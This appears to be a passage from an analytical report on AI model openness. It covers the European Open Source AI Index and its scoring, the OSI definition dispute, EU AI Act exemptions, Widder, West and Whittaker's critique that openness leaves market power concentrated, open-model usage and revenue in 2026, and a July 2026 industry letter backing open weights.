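The verdict on Mistral 3 is more debatable. On the day of its release in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing for publishing the weights but withholding the training data, and for conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". But Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* accurately lists the largest model, Mistral Large 3, as "open-weight". The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* called it "fully open source" because of its Apache licence, so at least some of the confusion came from the press. Three months earlier, Dingemanse had written that the index had got Mistral to change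 its wording from "open source" to "open weights". Liesenfeld's other complaint, that nobody can properly evaluate a model without knowing its data, holds whatever Mistral calls the model.

### Equal weights and judgement calls

Equal weighting lets a developer offset undisclosed data with high scores on other dimensions, such as documentation. In the earlier ranking, OpenChat 3.5, a chatbot built on Mistral 7B, and Open Assistant both scored 9.5 points, although Open Assistant disclosed its base data and fine-tuning data and OpenChat disclosed neither. OpenChat made up the difference partly by publishing its fine-tuned weights and a peer-reviewed paper. If the two data dimensions had counted double, Open Assistant would have led by two points. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and say that users who care most about data should weight it more heavily. They also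 predict that companies will lobby for the easiest dimensions to count most.

The same effect helps to explain why Llama 4 ranks ten places above Mistral Large 3, whose licence is far more permissive. Models with equal scores are also listed one after another, so the gap in scores may be small, but the order is still odd. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry credits Meta with a full model card and a description of the architecture, neither of which Mistral supplied. Meta says only that it trained the model on public and licensed material plus information from its own products, such as public Instagram posts. That is more than Mistral discloses, but too little for anyone to check whether the training data included copyrighted books or benchmark questions.

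The rating "partial" covers a wide range of cases. An early version of the European Open Source AI Index's entry for Mistral Large 3 reused evidence from the much older Mistral 7B. The reviewer wrote that the preprint "rehashes marketing blurbs" and gives no details about the datasets or the fine-tuning, "hence partial". By April 2026 the index had corrected the entry to say there was no preprint, but the model card link led to a page about a different company's model. Outsiders can catch such mistakes because the evidence is public. The reason BLOOMZ got only half a point for its fine-tuned weights is less clear, since the 2024 paper says they are openly available.

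The rule for licences has changed twice. In 2023 only a true open-source licence earned full marks. The 2024 paper also gave full marks to RAIL licences, on the grounds that restrictions on harmful uses add accountability. The index's criteria later specified OSI-approved licences throughout, including for the data. BLOOMZ has still stayed near the top because the licence is only one of many dimensions. The index has also dropped the software package and the API, leaving 12 dimensions, so a rank from 2026 is not strictly comparable with one from 2024.

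### Grades or a yes-or-no definition

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld also object in principle to yes-or-no definitions. They call openness composite, because a model has many parts, and graded, because a developer can release each part fully, partly or not at all. They compare their index with the World Press Freedom Index, which ranks countries by combining political, legal and cultural measures. A total score can still be divided into bands, like the EU's energy labels for appliances, or into "open" and "closed", but each step discards information. They consider a single criterion, such as an open licence, the worst choice, because a company can satisfy it by releasing only the weights, the part that reveals least.

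A single criterion is also easy to lobby against. The 2024 paper calls a licence and its definition "a single pressure point" for big companies, and compares the risk to what happened to fair-trade coffee. Fair trade began as a grassroots effort to get better terms for farmers and labourers. According to the paper, Starbucks and Nestlé diluted it and turned it into a marketing tool within a decade.

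In 2024 one of the researchers put this case to the OSI in Ferraioli's forum thread on training data, adding that a definition vague about data would be "toothless". The OSI's side replied that anyone who formalises degrees of openness is "playing exactly into the hands of the open washers". Companies have argued for decades that their restricted licences are open to some degree, and the reply cited Microsoft's Shared Source programme of the early 2000s, which let outsiders read some code without granting them the freedoms of open source. On this view, a developer either gives users control over the technology or doesn't, and an almost-open model should be classed with closed ones. The OSI's side suggested that the researchers add a column to their table showing whether each model passes the definition.

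As the researchers feared, Meta used the open-source label for models that offered little besides weights. A company with a middling score could also advertise that it is more open than its rivals, as the OSI fears, but the OSI's side gave no example of a company using the Radboud scores this way, and Lumo and Mistral got only bad publicity from them. The researchers' warning about a single criterion also doesn't fit the finished OSAID well. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a grade, but it requires code and a description of the data as well as weights.

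The disagreement narrows further when a regulator has to decide whether a model qualifies for an exemption. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that the regulator could set a cutoff on their scale. Companies would then lobby over the cutoff and the weight given to each criterion. Unlike a single "no", the scores would still show what a failing model was missing.

### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

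The EU AI Act places fewer duties on companies that release open-source models. Normally, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on the model. Article 53 exempts the company from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, with information about the architecture and how to use the model. If such a company is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there.

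The company must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft, predicted that what counts as a "sufficiently detailed summary" would become a "million dollar question". In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for this summary, in which the company lists the main datasets and the web domains from which it took most text. The company does not have to release the data itself, and the template requires much less detail than the OSAID's Data Information.

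The Commission's guidelines of the same month list licence terms that forfeit the exemption:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The Llama licences fail because of the 700-million-user threshold. Muse Spark Open probably fails too, since large companies need a separate licence to deploy it. An Apache licence has neither restriction, so a developer that uses one can qualify while disclosing almost nothing about its data beyond the required summary. This is close to the loophole the two researchers warned about.

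The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must provide the full documentation and assess and reduce the risks, whatever licence they use. In September 2026, when Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release falls into this class. Publishing such a model under an open-source licence would therefore not exempt Meta, but a developer of a small model could avoid much of the paperwork by doing so.

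## Widder, West and Whittaker: does openness spread power?

Even if a developer published everything that the OSI requires and the Radboud index assesses, most people still could not afford to build a rival model. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argued that openness by itself therefore does little to reduce large technology companies' control over AI. David Gray Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker at the Signal Foundation, which runs the Signal messaging app, and Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They wrote the paper after noticing that many of the companies lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation were the ones that open-source AI was supposed to challenge. They used the word "open" for anything marketed that way, including Llama 2, without endorsing the label,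 and took no position on whether openness is good in general.

*Nature* published a revised version in November 2024, Widder, Whittaker and West's *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which makes the same central argument. The 2023 version answers four claims from the policy debate and has a long section on OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that encouraged its staff to publish and later disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The *Nature* version concentrates on the resources needed to build AI and adds Nvidia's dominant share of the AI chip market. It also discusses antitrust enforcement and privacy law as remedies, which the 2023 conclusion did not mention. Its title overstates the case, because the three researchers accept that a handful of systems are open.

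### What openness offers

Widder and colleagues think openness can provide transparency, reusability and extensibility.

Transparency lets outsiders inspect the code, documentation and training data, but it does not ensure that anyone will. OpenSSL, the open-source encryption software used by two-thirds of the world's websites, was running on about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw. The flaw exposed passwords and other private data, and it was in code that anyone could have read. Language models are even harder to audit, because inspectors cannot tell from the code and data exactly how a model will behave in a given setting.

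Reusability means that others may run the model and build it into products, if they can pay for the computing. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a model that could run on a laptop, but took down their public chatbot because of its cost and false answers. The 2023 paper also cites an "armchair estimate" that answering ChatGPT's users took more computing each week than training GPT-4 had.

Extensibility means that others can adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This is far cheaper than training from scratch, but the original developer has already chosen the data and made most of the decisions that shape the model. In their 2023 paper, Widder, West and Whittaker call fine-tuned products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". That describes the market fairly but undervalues the products. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its records gets something useful even if Meta's position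 doesn't change.

### Five resources

The researchers then ask which components of AI a developer can give away, and models are the easiest. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under the MIT licence, with its weights, details of its training and an open dataset. Yet EleutherAI relied on donations and sponsorship from companies including Google and the cloud provider CoreWeave. BigScience was a rare exception because it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, though the model later ran on Amazon's cloud.

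Developers can also publish data, but raw data takes work to turn into a usable training set. Anyone may download Common Crawl, a regularly updated collection of web pages. To train BLOOM, BigScience combined 498 datasets and removed spam and computer code, partly by hand. Publishing data can also hurt the people it came from. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, refuses to simply open-source its language data because many Māori lack the resources to benefit from open technology, while richer outsiders could exploit the data. Instead, it uses a licence based on guardianship. Critics of the OSAID who want all training data published rarely discuss this risk.

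Labour is harder to share. People label the data, rate a model's answers and filter out abusive material. Through the outsourcing firm Sama, OpenAI hired workers in Kenya to read disturbing text for low wages. A developer can publish the ratings these workers produce, but another developer who needs new ratings must pay workers to produce them. Companies disclose little about working conditions, and hardly anyone calls that a lack of openness. None of the Radboud index's 14 dimensions covers working conditions.

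Development frameworks are the software libraries that programmers use to build and train models. The two main ones in 2023, PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google, were already open source. Meta had moved PyTorch to a foundation, but three of its four lead contributors still worked for Meta and the fourth had previously. Google designed TensorFlow to work well with its chips, which it rents out through its cloud business. Anyone may copy and change these libraries, but the companies that pay for them influence how researchers work and benefit when new models fit their systems.

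Full disclosure of a model would still leave its users dependent on a few suppliers of computing power. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train AI, and most developers train models with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which works only on Nvidia's chips. Code written for CUDA needs changes before it runs on a competitor's hardware, so CUDA helps Nvidia keep its customers. OpenAI released Triton as an open alternative, but in 2023 it also worked only on Nvidia chips.

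### How giving a model away can pay

Widder and colleagues find precedents in the history of open-source software. In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in Linux, largely to weaken Microsoft. Amazon built its own version of the MongoDB database, an open-source project it had not started, and profited by selling it as a cloud service.

Google's Android is the closest precedent for what Widder, West and Whittaker expect of AI. Google released the operating system as open source in 2007, which attracted app developers, whose apps attracted phone buyers. In 2022 the British competition authority found that this had encouraged competition among apps but had not made it easier to launch a rival operating system. The open licence did not prevent market concentration, and the European Commission still fined Google more than $4 billion over Android.

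A company that releases a base AI model can also use the improvements other people make to it. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", because outsiders were building on Meta's design and Meta could put their work into its own products. But Meta's models later fell behind, and the company now keeps its best one closed.

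Selling something else alongside a model has proved a more lasting reason to release its weights. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model". IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models, and Nvidia sells more hardware when more people run its Nemotron models.

### Openness in the fight over regulation

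While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google warned that the law would discourage open collaboration. The head of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and a trade group representing IBM, Oracle and Cisco made similar arguments. Widder and colleagues found this odd, because under the draft, developers would have to document their systems and assess risks, which is much of what openness is supposed to make possible. They also cite the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that exempting the developers of large open models could burden small firms, because the duties may then fall on the start-ups that fine-tune those models.

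The researchers are equally suspicious of claims that openness is dangerous. In May 2023 OpenAI opposed licences or audits for existing models but wanted such rules for much more capable ones, which its challengers might have built. Microsoft, as OpenAI's main backer and GitHub's owner, stood to gain from either argument. But a company's interest in an argument doesn't make it wrong, and the researchers agree that open models help auditors and that fine-tuning makes AI cheaper to adapt. They object when lobbyists go on to claim that openness will break up the industry's concentration.

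On this analysis, a model that met every definition of open source would leave market power largely in place. Whether or not anyone publishes a model, antitrust authorities can act against a company that uses its control of chips or cloud services to shut out rivals, and privacy law can limit the personal data that large platforms collect and train on.

### Use and revenue in 2026

Open models have since become much more popular but earn little. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as finding that open models process 20% of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but receive only 4% of revenue. Mozilla itself puts their use at "roughly a third", with the same 4% of revenue.

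The lower figure matches a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Eastwood summarises in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Nagle and Yue measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies and handles about 1% of worldwide spending on running models. Their data are from 2025, so the 20% figure is probably out of date. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives newer figures from a similar service, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record day on that service in August.

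| Source | Where and when | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood, on Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel's gateway, 22 August 2026 | 62% | Not given |

Vercel counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight, so its July figures for open-weight models leave out models such as Nvidia's. That month Anthropic, which sells only closed models, accounted for 65% of the spending and 30% of the tokens.

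Open models' small share of revenue gives the 2023 argument less support than it seems to, because cheaper models bring in less money for the same amount of work. In Nagle and Yue's data, a million tokens cost 23 cents on an open model and $1.86 on a closed one, and users of open models keep the difference. Revenue share is a better guide to who can pay to train the next model, and there the closed companies have a large advantage. Neither service's data covers the models that organisations run on their own machines. These organisations pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens, and much of that money presumably goes to Nvidia.

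Running a model has also become much cheaper. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, puts the price of GPT-4-level performance at 40 cents per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier, and Mozilla attributes most of the fall to open-weight releases. This weakens the claim that running costs make reuse impractical, at least for models of that level. Most local machines still can't run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

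The platform Hugging Face hosts over two million models, but the Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. Everyone who builds on those 200 inherits their developers' decisions, much as the 2023 paper describes. But the figure is weak evidence about market power, because it doesn't show how many companies made the 200 models, and downloads don't measure use.

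### More suppliers, and new ones

Once a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company can host the model and compete on price. Nagle and Yue compare this to a commodity market. If one host raises its price, a customer can switch to another that runs the same model. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, decides who may sell it. Some developers of open models are now trying to recover part of that control, as Meta did with the licence for Muse Spark Open. Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3, according to RedMonk, and Alibaba put commercial restrictions on its largest Qwen model.

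China's progress is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which said that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems. DeepSeek and Moonshot were start-ups. Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if two American models, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, had not been released in October 2026. In early 2025, a month after DeepSeek published a strong model, Nvidia's market value temporarily fell by more than half a trillion dollars.

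However, these challengers are not ordinary users. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and the Chinese government supports the industry through means including an $8 billion investment fund. Large American companies also remain strong in open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the adoption expected for models of their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had less than expected.

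There is therefore good evidence that access has widened, because people can run better models, at lower prices and from more suppliers, than when the paper appeared. Control has spread less. More companies compete to build leading models, but the people who download them still don't decide what data goes into the next version, whether its weights will be published, or what the chips will cost.

### The July 2026 letter

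In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) describes as a public case to lawmakers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the first signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and by the end of the week RedMonk counted 235 companies. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also includes Amazon, AMD, Mozilla and EleutherAI, but not Anthropic.

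The signatories want policymakers to:

- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- distinguish ordinary training on another model's outputs from unlawful copying of closed models

Much of this resembles the lobbying of 2023. The letter begins with the success of open-source software and moves straight on to AI models. It says open weights create competition in chips and cloud services, and its signatories include the leading sellers of both. It does not mention antitrust enforcement, and it commits nobody to releasing training data or any other resource.

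钟 (2026) reports in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, that the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser asked when Nvidia would open CUDA and its chip drivers. Other developers replied with lists of projects that Nvidia and Microsoft had already opened. Schrittwieser's employer competes with open models, but the question concerns the resource that the 2023 paper described as hardest to share.

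In other respects the letter is better than the rhetoric the researchers criticised. It uses the term "open weights" rather than calling every downloadable model open source, and it admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Many signatories are small companies or non-profits that a ban would hurt. The request for wider access to computing power addresses the shortage that Widder and colleagues identified. But they had also pointed out that publicly funded computing usually comes through contracts with the large cloud companies, so some of the money would probably go to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.
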